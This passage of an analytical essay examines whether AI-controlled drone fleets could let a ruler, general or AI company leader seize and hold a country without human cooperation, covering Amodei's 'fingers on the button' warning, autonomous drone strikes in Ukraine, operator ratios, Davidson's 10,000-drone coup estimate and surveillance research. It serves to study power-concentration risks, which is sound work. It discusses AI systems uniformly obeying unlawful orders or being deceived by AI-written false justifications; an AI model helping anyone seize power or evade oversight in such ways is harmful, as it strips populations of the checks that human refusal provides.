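Soldiers don't decide independently either. Suppose that half the time all 20 units act together, with a 0.9 probability of obeying, and the rest of the time each decides alone. Each unit still obeys 90 percent of the time, but the chance that all 20 obey rises from 0.12 to 0.51. For the plan that needs only 16 units, the chance falls slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93, because the whole force may now refuse at once. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 feared something like this collective refusal.

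AI could make officers' decisions more alike even if they keep their jobs. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on shared models lose the variety of judgement that lets some of them notice what the models miss. Twenty officers who ask the same system whether an order is lawful may therefore provide fewer than 20 independent checks.

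Machines that run the same software might all refuse unlawful orders together if their developers had trained them to. That would be a stronger check than any human army has offered. But a false legal justification that deceived one machine would probably deceive the rest, and Forethought expects leaders to use AI to write such justifications.

The figure of 0.9 for the controller is also too simple. A ruler can choose one person much more carefully than 20. But a controller who commands the whole force can remove the ruler, as the Praetorians removed emperors, but without having to persuade fellow guards. The ruler is safest holding the controls himself, though he still has to trust whoever maintains the software.

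### Too few fingers on the button

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that autocracies have been limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He imagined millions or billions of armed drones, controlled by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

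Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also worries about democracies. Democracies have rules that keep their armed forces from turning on the public, such as the Posse Comitatus Act in the United States, which restricts the use of the army for law enforcement. He thinks AI could make it possible to get around these rules because it takes so few people to operate. He also doesn't think a balance of power between states would protect their citizens. Several governments with powerful AI might be unable to conquer one another, but each could still repress its own population, which would have nothing comparable.

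Even so, he doesn't want democracies to give up these weapons. He argues that drones have been key to Ukraine's defence and would probably be key to Taiwan's. He treats mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, but he calls for caution with autonomous weapons and oversight of them, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk on 27 February. Hours later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave two reasons for the restriction on weapons. The first was that current AI was not reliable enough and might shoot a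 civilian or a friendly soldier. The second was that one person or a small group could control 10 million drones, and he said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported the same warning in March, along with his point that soldiers can refuse unlawful commands.

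Better engineering would address the worry about reliability but not the one about oversight, because a fleet that never missed or malfunctioned would be even more useful to someone who wanted to seize power. A commenter on a forum copy of *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) complained that the company's objection to autonomous weapons amounted to "not wrong but early". This fairly describes the reliability argument, and Amodei told CBS that he was not categorically against such weapons, but the commenter overlooks his separate point about oversight.

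Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic's position was very reasonable because large language models are poorly suited to autonomous weapons. But he objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what people mean by it. That ambiguity matters because a drone can select targets with much simpler software than a language model, so a company that withholds its language models may do little to stop an army from building such drones.

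Other critics doubt that an AI company can be much of a restraint. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need* points out that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all decided some time ago to become defence contractors. An essay in Small Wars Journal, mainly about jobs, accuses Anthropic of warning about mass unemployment while signing a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Kent raised the opposite concern, asking why a private company should have a say when Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that AI was newer than aircraft and developing faster, but agreed that Congress should decide in the long run.

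Kent's question is a good one, because an executive who can withhold an army's software is also close to controlling its weapons. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, though he ranks them below China, the democracies and other autocracies with large data centres. Forethought puts the leaders of AI projects among the biggest risks. They differ partly because they expect different things of the technology. Amodei thinks companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, while Forethought's secret build-up scenario assumes AI good enough to supply much of the infrastructure.

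### Why armies might automate anyway

A government could fear all this and still automate its army. Suppose two rival states both prefer to keep human soldiers, because each worries about what a future leader might do with machines. Each also fears sending a human army against an automated one. If each could see that the other was holding back, both might hold back. But a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that attacks without it, so neither state can tell, and both automate. Torges calls matching an adversary's automation a "forced move". A state that wants a military advantage more than it fears a coup will automate regardless of what its rival does.

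The speed of combat adds to the pressure for autonomy. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that advanced AI could make war too fast for human thought, in which case an army that waited for a person to approve each attack would lose to one that didn't. Forethought expects the pressure to become intense once millions of AI researchers are improving weapons, and it expects officials to dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. It is easier to argue for autonomy by pointing to a rival's new drones than to argue against it by pointing to a coup that hasn't happened. Amodei has made a similar argument about rivals himself, telling CBS that the United States might at some point need a vast drone fleet because its adversaries would have one.

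One objection is that armies prize control and so will adopt such machines slowly. There is good evidence that leaders want to keep control of their most important decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no leader is likely to hand nuclear decisions to AI, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Military scholars also have doubts about automating lesser decisions. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* warns that compressing human judgements into fast automated workflows could have catastrophic ethical and legal consequences, and that tracing an AI system's output back to its data is not enough for military accountability.

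A ruler who insists on making every important decision personally has no reason to want subordinates who make their own. He would reject a machine that chose when to go to war, but might welcome one that carried out his orders without discussion. Officers have more reason to oppose automation, because they would lose influence and have to answer for a machine's mistakes. How fast an army automates may therefore depend on whether its officers can resist the head of state.

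Recent experience suggests that armed forces can adopt AI quickly when it doesn't fire weapons itself. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, GenAI.mil, has reached 1.5 million users. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Claude through Maven, a targeting and planning platform, in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace the people who are supposed to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

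None of these systems replaces an infantry battalion, so they are only weak evidence that armies will soon give up their soldiers. But they make it harder to believe that every military will remain cautious. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) adds that military AI becomes difficult to remove once armed forces have built it into their systems and institutions. An army that automated hastily during a war could find afterwards that it no longer had enough trained people to reverse the change.

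A ruler who mainly fears his own soldiers could start by replacing the palace guard with automated weapons, without waiting for a war or until he could replace the rest of the army. The guard is small enough to replace early, and palace guards have removed many rulers.

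## What can drone swarms do today, and how many people do they still need?

As of late 2026, drones can fly much of a mission alone, and in a few reported cases they have also chosen what to attack. Machines do far less of the loading, repair and supply work that keeps drones in the air. News about swarms is hard to judge because the same headline can describe a staged demonstration, a combat experiment or a tool that soldiers use every day. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes "swarm" as one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, since people routinely apply it to large Russian Shahed drone attacks, which need not involve any coordination.

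### Two attacks in which drones chose their targets

The first reported killing by autonomous drones took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, but became public only in June 2026. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who described the test to *New Scientist*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), people chose only the area and the moment. The ten drones then cut their communications link, used onboard AI to search for targets and attacked without human input in the final decision. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that everything the drone sees "will be killed."

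The ten drones had no link, so they sent back no video. Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed the test, and its official position is that it has no weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The only evidence is therefore that inspection and the word of one man in the drone business. The claim is still plausible, because the task was fairly easy. Where everybody in an area is an enemy, a drone only has to recognise a person or a vehicle. To enforce a curfew, it would also have to recognise who had permission to be out, such as a nurse.

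The evidence is better for an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*) that a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station, crashed into a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two other people. Investigators found no antenna through which an operator could have steered it. They found an unencrypted commercial Nvidia minicomputer, so they could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate and its code for recognising targets. They concluded that people had chosen the petrol station and that the drone selected its exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks.

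The drone had therefore selected an object, and the people died because they were nearby when it crashed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. Most of the findings come from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the newspaper's photographs show wreckage from other drones, not from the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were its products. This is decent evidence that Russia flies drones with such computers, but it doesn't establish what happened at the petrol station.

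About six drones flew together that day, and none of them transmitted radio signals. They may all have been autonomous weapons, but they were probably not a swarm, because they had no obvious way to coordinate. It is also unclear how much the ten drones near Chasiv Yar coordinated after they cut their link. Both armies are still experimenting with weapons like these. According to Meduza, they have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target an operator has already chosen.

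### One soldier and 200 drones

The largest swarms have appeared in demonstrations. In January 2026 Chinese state television broadcast a test by the National University of Defence Technology, a military university, in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones, as NDTV reported. The trade site DroneXL (2026) added that the drones were fixed-wing aircraft launched from several vehicles at the same time. Software kept the drones in formation and divided tasks among them. These accounts don't indicate that the drones chose whom to attack, or that anyone tried to jam them or shoot them down.

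CETC, a Chinese state company, has claimed that one person can control 96 of its drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes CETC engineers as saying that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal", and says that similar claims from Chinese civilian firms make this somewhat more credible. Videos from the Chinese army and CETC are reasonable evidence of what the software can do in friendly conditions. But the army and the company chose what to film, so the videos are poor evidence of the number of drones per operator that a Chinese unit could sustain in a war.

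DroneXL wrote in January that the United States had not publicly matched the Chinese test. Several Pentagon programmes might do so. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which also began in January, aims to let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a Pentagon statement that the work has advanced but that results will come only when the programme ends. A later DroneXL article reported that SpaceX is competing in a Pentagon contest to build swarms that obey spoken commands. The Drone Dominance Program is mainly about buying drones in quantity, and those drones will not necessarily operate as a swarm. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported plans to buy about 60,000 small drones.

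In June 2026 the American company Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had flown two very different types of drone together in Oklahoma, a long-endurance aircraft that relayed messages and a fast attack drone from a European manufacturer. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) describes the software changing routes and passing targets from one drone to another in flight without human help. This is the company's account of its own trial, but if it is accurate, the software removes a real obstacle, because armies own equipment from many makers and a swarm that works with only one model would be of limited use.

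### What Ukrainian units use every day

Swarms in regular combat use have been much smaller. The best-documented ones run on software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. In 2025 an officer whose unit had used the system more than a hundred times described a standard operation with one reconnaissance drone and two that carried small bombs, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. Other swarms reportedly had eight drones, and the company had tested 25 together. In the three-drone operation, a person assigned the target area, then the reconnaissance drone mapped a route and the other two decided when to drop their bombs, according to UNITED24 Media.

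Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems themselves, give a much larger number in *NATO Drones*. They write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but "supported" is a broad word, and the figure shouldn't be read as 100,000 swarm attacks. They also stress that an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack.

Some of the most useful automation is for delivering cargo rather than choosing targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights in which an operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes over each drone only for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

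Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, works in a similar way. Its targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way, and pilots used to spend most of their time flying there. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that the unit now assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

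Suppose a flight lasts 55 minutes and needs the pilot for five of them. One pilot could in theory handle 11 bombers if the flights were perfectly staggered. If all 11 arrive together, ten have to wait while their batteries run down. The number of drones one person can handle therefore depends on how often the drones need a person and whether they need that person at the same time. A force using a hundred drones to respond to a hundred incidents across a city at once would need far more operators than a force flying a hundred bombers on a long flight, unless the drones could act without approval. A ruler with few trusted operators therefore has a strong reason to remove the approval step.

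### What a swarm must do, and where it fails

A swarm has to find its way, recognise things, divide up the work and stay in touch. Each of these can go wrong.

GPS is easy to jam, so many drones now navigate by comparing what their cameras see with stored pictures of the ground. This works badly in fog or when snow has changed the view. Wind is also a problem, and *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that Ukrainian drone operators must learn aviation meteorology. Even if the controls are automated, software or whoever orders the flight still has to judge when conditions are too bad.

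Jamming also disrupts the link between drone and operator. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which CSIS says can reach up to 10 kilometres and cannot be jammed. But an enemy can cut a cable, as Sam Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, said of ground robots in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025). A drone that needs no link avoids both problems, but nobody can call it back.

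Drones in a swarm can communicate directly with their neighbours at short range, which is harder to jam than a long link to an operator. But the number of messages can grow much faster than the swarm. If every drone sends a message to every other drone, three drones exchange 6 messages, 25 exchange 600 and 200 exchange 39,800. Ukrainian officers told reporters that early swarms had overloaded their networks with data, according to DroneXL (2025). Designers can reduce the traffic by having drones send less data or use relays.

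Software seems to be best at dividing up the work. Fink and Westlake describe programs that help determine which drone should continue a mission, given its position, load and chances of survival. If a battery runs out, another drone can take over, but someone still has to supply the next battery. A small Mavic quadcopter can watch a place for 30 to 40 minutes before it returns, so watching one street corner for 24 hours takes between 36 and 48 flights. Docking stations can recharge some small drones automatically, though that is much easier on a police station roof than near a front line.

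Interception has also become common. A Ukrainian crew told Kyiv Post's *‘Belgorod?* that it had lost more of its large drones to interceptors before the aircraft could manoeuvre out of the way. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has chosen four weapons that use beams such as lasers or microwaves to defend bases in the United States against drones. These defences matter a great deal if part of an army resists a coup, but an unarmed crowd has none of them.

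Mistaken identity would be a problem even against an unarmed crowd. According to CSIS, Israeli officers told the New York Times that facial recognition software in Gaza struggled with partly covered faces and grainy drone footage, and sometimes wrongly linked people to Hamas. Better cameras would help, but software that matches a face correctly will still pick out the wrong person if the database entry is wrong. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy can speed up the consequences of bad information. Such errors would undermine a ruler who needs people to believe they are safe if they comply.

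### How many people stand behind each drone

The usual figures on drone crews count very different groups of people. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary by Richard Drake, puts the number needed to sustain operations with one older, large drone at up to 150–200, including several maintenance crews, pilots and targeting crews. Drake doesn't name a model, but the best-known drone of this general kind is the American MQ-9 Reaper, which a pilot and a sensor operator fly from the ground. Cheap drones need far fewer people each, though Drake notes that most still have one operator apiece.

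Swarmer's founder told Defense One that the company's software had cut the team for a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. A typical swarm had three drones, so the smaller team had one person per drone. The table assumes that the nine-person team also flew three drones.

| Force | People counted | Drones | Drones per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older large drone | up to 150–200, with maintenance and targeting crews | 1 | 0.005–0.007 |
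| Ukrainian team without swarm software | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Typical Swarmer mission in 2025 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Lasar's Group raid | 1 pilot | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| Chinese demonstration | 1 soldier | more than 200 | more than 200 |

On paper, the Chinese soldier controls at least 30,000 times as many drones per person as the crew of an older large drone. Much of that gap comes from not counting the people who built, transported, fuelled or charged the 200 aircraft, loaded them on to vehicles and, presumably, collected them afterwards. The same caution applies to a NATO exercise that DroneXL mentions, in which ten Ukrainian drone operators wiped out two simulated battalions in a day, because that count includes only the operators.

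A little algebra shows why a better operator ratio eventually stops shrinking the organisation. If a force has *n* drones, each operator controls *r* of them and each drone needs *m* support workers, the total number of people is

*n*/*r* + *nm*.

A force of 1,000 drones with one support worker for every two drones, a ratio assumed purely for illustration, would need 1,500 people if each operator controlled one drone. It would need 600 people at ten drones per operator, 510 at 100, and 501 at 1,000. Beyond 100 drones per operator, nearly all further savings would have to come from automating the support work.

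Armies seem to expect that they will still need people. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, he also announced new job categories and career paths for specialists in autonomy. Automation can even add work. Euromaidan Press reported that, according to Yevhen Lesin of a Ukrainian drone brigade, launching interceptors automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and takes more people.

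### Which of these people could still stop the force

Drone operators can stop an attack at once by refusing to carry it out, and for now they are hard to replace quickly. Ukrainian military courses take 39 days for a Mavic, 40 to 45 for a Vampire bomber and close to two months for the small attack drones that pilots fly using video goggles, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*. LSE IDEAS (2026), a think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success. The think tank uses this figure to argue for more training, but the figure seems hard to measure precisely.

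Swarm software is eroding this advantage. Defense One suggests that future missions may need only regular soldiers who can set basic instructions. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that Swarmer aims to replace all drone operators, but she found nobody willing to predict when that would fully happen. Progress has been uneven but quick. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning. Thirteen months later, if the investigators in Zaporizhzhia are right, Russia was sending out drones that no pilot could correct.

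Even where operators remain, a crowd may be unable to reach them. *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*, a Ukrainian report on satellite-controlled cargo drones, mentions an Orion unit operator working from western Ukraine, far from the front. A crowd can't plead with an operator in another province the way the crowds in Leipzig and Turkey could with the men sent against them. Whoever runs the satellite network could cut the link, but drones that navigate and attack on their own don't need one.

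Intelligence analysts have already lost much of their work to software. According to *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty, 2026), the head of US intelligence said in 2019 that, if trends continued, American agencies would need more than eight million people just to analyse images. AI can now scan much of that material. CSIS reports that Israeli officers once identified about 50 targets a year in Gaza by hand, whereas an AI system called Gospel could produce more than 100 a day for people to review. One analyst admitted to spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one willing person could approve 180 attacks an hour. An analyst who refused would be easy to replace, because the job now requires little analysis.

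In the Orion unit's area, heavy drones also now carry food and equipment that soldiers previously had to deliver by vehicle under fire. Ground robots are less capable, but they have carried out assaults and taken Russian soldiers prisoner, which shows that a machine can sometimes make people obey without killing them. Soldiers usually control these robots remotely. Oleh Fedoryshyn of DevDroid, a Ukrainian robot maker, told reporters that its robots drive themselves only across short stretches where the link fails, since a cratered dirt road is much harder to navigate than a marked highway. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. Remotely controlled machines still need operators to do this, and holding a line is very different from searching flats or guarding a prison.

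There is little sign that robots have replaced mechanics, armourers and launch crews. The crew that Kyiv Post visited launched its heavier aircraft with a catapult, which took enough strength that the soldiers trained for it. If such people stayed at home, a force would start to lose capacity within hours or days, though usually gradually. If half the ground crews left, perhaps half the drones could still fly, and that might be enough for a ruler who only needed to clear one public square.

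Programmers' power takes longer to have an effect. RUSI's commentary cites two of the institute's researchers, who found that drones in Ukraine need new software, sensors or radios every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, because the enemy keeps adapting. Drones used against a population without jammers would need fewer updates, and AI can now write much of the code. Factory workers could stop a long war by striking, but a government with tens of thousands of drones in storage might not need the workers for months.

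Unlike soldiers facing a crowd, a mechanic who changes a drone's motor may not know where it is going, and can learn what it did only afterward. A ruler could also recruit mechanics abroad, as French kings recruited Swiss guards, or keep them in separate workshops where they hear little about one another. The mechanics could still ground the force if they all refused to work, but probably only after its first attack.

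## How much automated force would it take to seize and hold a country?

Seizing a government can take much less force than holding a country, as the leaders of the Kapp Putsch discovered in Germany in March 1920. A brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin, the rest of the army declined to stop it, and the elected government fled. But the trade unions called a general strike, civil servants ignored the new chancellor, Wolfgang Kapp, and the central bank refused him money, and he gave up after four days.

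### Ten thousand drones

Tom Davidson has suggested that seizing a country might take "as few as just 10,000 drones". He gave this figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, when Rob Wiblin asked him for the smallest set of robots that could carry out a coup.

Davidson based this on past coups rather than on what any particular drone can do. In some of those coups, a few battalions captured the symbolic targets and arrested the politicians while the rest of the army, seeing who was likely to win, stood aside. In his scenario, drones replace the battalions. He also assumed AI that was very good at political strategy, so that it could build alliances and make the plotters look stronger than they were.

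The Pentagon plans to buy 60,000 small drones, enough for six forces of 10,000. If the estimate is right, it is mostly because of the political strategy and the bystanders. There is much less evidence about how that strategy would work, or how bystanders would respond, if the force were made up of machines.

Such a force might also need more people than it replaced. With one support worker for every two drones, 10,000 drones would need 5,000 support workers, plus 100 operators even if each controlled 100 drones. A few battalions might have 2,000 soldiers. The drone force would need fewer people than that only if each support worker could look after more than five drones. Thousands of people are unlikely to keep a plan secret unless most of them don't know what the flight is for.

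Drones are also worse than soldiers at some of the work. A soldier can guard a doorway all night, but if a small quadcopter flies for 35 minutes and then needs an hour to recharge, little more than a third of the fleet can be in the air at any moment. Drones can kill a minister or frighten one into hiding, but they can't easily arrest one or make a television crew put the new leader on air.

The bystanders may behave differently as well. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup are reluctant to fight their own countrymen, but that reason doesn't apply to drones. An officer who would never fire on a fellow battalion might readily shoot down machines, especially if they belonged to a company rather than the army. But he might also be more afraid of them, because he couldn't persuade them to back down.

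Davidson was thinking mainly of the United States, which has never had a military coup. The armies that stood aside in past coups were mostly in countries where officers had seen coups before and could imagine one succeeding. Even so, about half of all coup attempts failed. The figure of 10,000 therefore seems believable for a president or senior general whom many officers would half expect to obey, but much too low for a company executive whom the armed forces would treat as an attacker.

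Davidson doesn't claim that 10,000 drones could hold the country afterwards. If only the military had been automated, he told 80,000 Hours, Americans would still regard the new government as illegitimate and everything would come to a halt. He thinks machines could change this because they would fire on protesters when human soldiers might not, and robots could do the work of people who refused. Either task would require far more than 10,000 drones.

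### Twenty per thousand

Military planners' rule of thumb for holding a country is that pacifying a hostile population takes about 20 security personnel per thousand inhabitants. This number per thousand is called the force ratio. The rule is associated with James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For a series of past operations, Quinlivan divided the number of soldiers and police by the population in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25 per thousand.

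Quinlivan counted inhabitants rather than rebels because most of the work is protecting and controlling ordinary people. Somebody has to guard each village, check who enters it and keep food from reaching the rebels' camps, whether there are 50 rebels or 500. The table applies several of his ratios to a country of 10 million people.

| Case | Security personnel per thousand | Equivalent for 10 million people |
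|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after the 1945 surrender, policing phase | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States, early 1990s | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| Punjab, India, campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 | 57,000 |
| Dominican Republic, American intervention of 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 |
| Malaya in the early 1950s | about 20 | 200,000 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 | 200,000 |

Punjab is the most relevant of these cases to a ruler with no scruples. Human rights organisations accused the security forces there of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Brutality may have reduced the number of people the government needed, but the campaign still took 115,000.

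Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and later researchers have found little evidence for a threshold. Jeffrey Friedman, in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), assembled data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. If 20 per thousand were a real threshold, governments that reached it should have won much more often than those that fell just short. Friedman found no reliable cut-off at 20 or at the other levels planners had proposed.

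Other studies disagree even about what to count. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a British defence study that compared the size of government forces with the number of rebels in 34 conflicts. Governments with ten times as many people as the rebels had a 47 percent chance of success, and those with a hundred times as many had only a 77 percent chance. According to Small Wars Journal, one American analysis dropped the ratio of troops to civilians because it did not correlate significantly with the outcome, while another, from 2009, kept that ratio and rejected the count of rebels as unreliable.

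Troop numbers may still matter despite these results. Governments send the most troops to the places where they are in most trouble, so a simple comparison will understate how much the troops help. The 20-per-thousand rule may be too demanding for a domestic ruler. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that foreign expeditions have needed a denser force than governments fighting at home. A home government already has police stations, tax records and officials who speak the language. So 200,000 is best read as a rough figure for a population in which many people are resisting and some of them are armed. Controlling a resigned population might take only the 23,000 needed for ordinary policing.

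Drones could do some of the work of those 200,000 people. Watching is the easiest part, though a fixed camera usually does it better. Covering 10,000 street corners with small quadcopters would take at least 360,000 flights a day, or 36 for each corner. Drones could also chase a car, deliver supplies to an outpost and attack an armed group in the open. They are poor at searching a flat, taking a prisoner to a cell, questioning a witness or working out which of two neighbours is lying. Aircraft can punish a village for not paying its taxes, as British aircraft did in Iraq in the 1920s, but people still have to collect the money.

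Quinlivan wrote that infantry had to make up most of the force in operations of this kind. If watching, guarding and pursuit make up half the work of a 200,000-person force, and machines take over all of it, the ruler still needs 100,000 people. To manage with 5,000 loyalists, he would need machines to do 97.5 percent of the work. That would mean automating the searches and the prisons too, and no army has robots that can do this.

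Davidson imagines another approach, in which a million drones follow individuals around and make sure they do their work. In a country of 10 million, that is one drone for every ten people, and fewer when some are recharging. Most people also spend most of the day indoors, where it is easier to track them by phone than by drone.

Still, the main effect of such weapons may be to deter resistance, which a count of tasks would miss. The Americans needed few police to occupy Germany because the Germans had been thoroughly beaten and hardly anyone was fighting. If people believed that a machine would find and kill anyone who resisted, fewer might resist, and the ruler could manage with a force closer to 2 per thousand people than 20. Whether they would believe it depends on how well the machines could identify who was resisting.

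### Knowing whom to punish

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas developed the standard account of this problem in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He distinguished selective violence, which targets people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets them for where they live or which group they belong to. Selective violence gives people a reason to obey, but people facing indiscriminate violence may be safer with the rebels.

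Suppose a regime punishes 30 percent of the people who help the resistance and 28 percent of those who don't. Obeying lowers a person's risk of punishment by only two percentage points. Tripling the number of drones won't help if the regime still can't tell the two groups apart. If it learns enough to punish 30 percent of the helpers and 1 percent of everybody else, obeying lowers the risk by 29 points, and the regime uses far less violence.

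In the civil wars that Kalyvas studied, armed forces learned whom to punish mostly from neighbours, who denounced one another out of conviction, fear or private spite. People informed when they expected the force to stay and protect them, so it had to be present in a village before it could get this information. A fleet of drones that visits for half an hour has the firepower to punish people but lacks the lasting presence that led neighbours to inform.

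Indiscriminate violence can suppress resistance or strengthen it. Jason Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar unshelled villages, and found that rebel attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others. In South Vietnam, by contrast, Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) found that American bombing of hamlets shifted control towards the communist insurgents. A ruler might terrify a small region into silence this way, particularly one whose output he doesn't need, but it is a much worse way to govern people whose work supports the regime.

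East Germany shows how much labour it used to take to gather good information. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and about 180,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. That is roughly 17 per thousand people, nearly the ratio of soldiers and police in Malaya, and it excludes East Germany's ordinary police and army. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that AI has made this human network look archaic. Software can now do the jobs that took so many people, such as reading letters, listening to calls and keeping files.

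But the Stasi's information didn't save the regime. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in Leipzig, and the police there still pulled back. Information and force each make the other more useful, so a ruler with plenty of one gains most from more of the other. A government that already has willing gunmen may therefore gain more from better surveillance than from more armed drones.

### What AI surveillance has done to protest

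The most careful evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined news reports of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition. The data included 9,267 incidents of unrest and almost three million procurement contracts, according to MIT News. More than 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software. One, for a police department in Heilongjiang province, specified a system that covered at least 30 million people.

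Police forces bought more of this technology after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases over the next quarter (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies).

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that buy the most are the ones that expect the most protests. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how likely unrest is but which the police can't control. They found that weather that favours unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already accumulated more police AI. Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible, rather than some general feature of high-tech cities.

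The same study found that police agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and that a larger share of those they hired were skilled desk workers. Surveillance therefore seems to have replaced some police labour already, which is relevant to the force ratio. But Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines cameras and facial recognition software separately. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from 577,637 locations, then matched them with 136,330 protests and with each city's purchases of facial recognition. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the association was strongest where cameras were densest. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the total number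 of protests in a city. In the most heavily monitored places they reduced protests within 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

This is probably because a camera alone only makes people careful where they stand, whereas police can use facial recognition to identify protesters and visit the organisers before the next protest. The city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy such software may differ in other ways, such as having more competent police. But it agrees with the weather study, which has a stronger design. Both studies mostly cover ordinary Chinese protests, which tend to be about wages, land or housing and seldom threaten the government.

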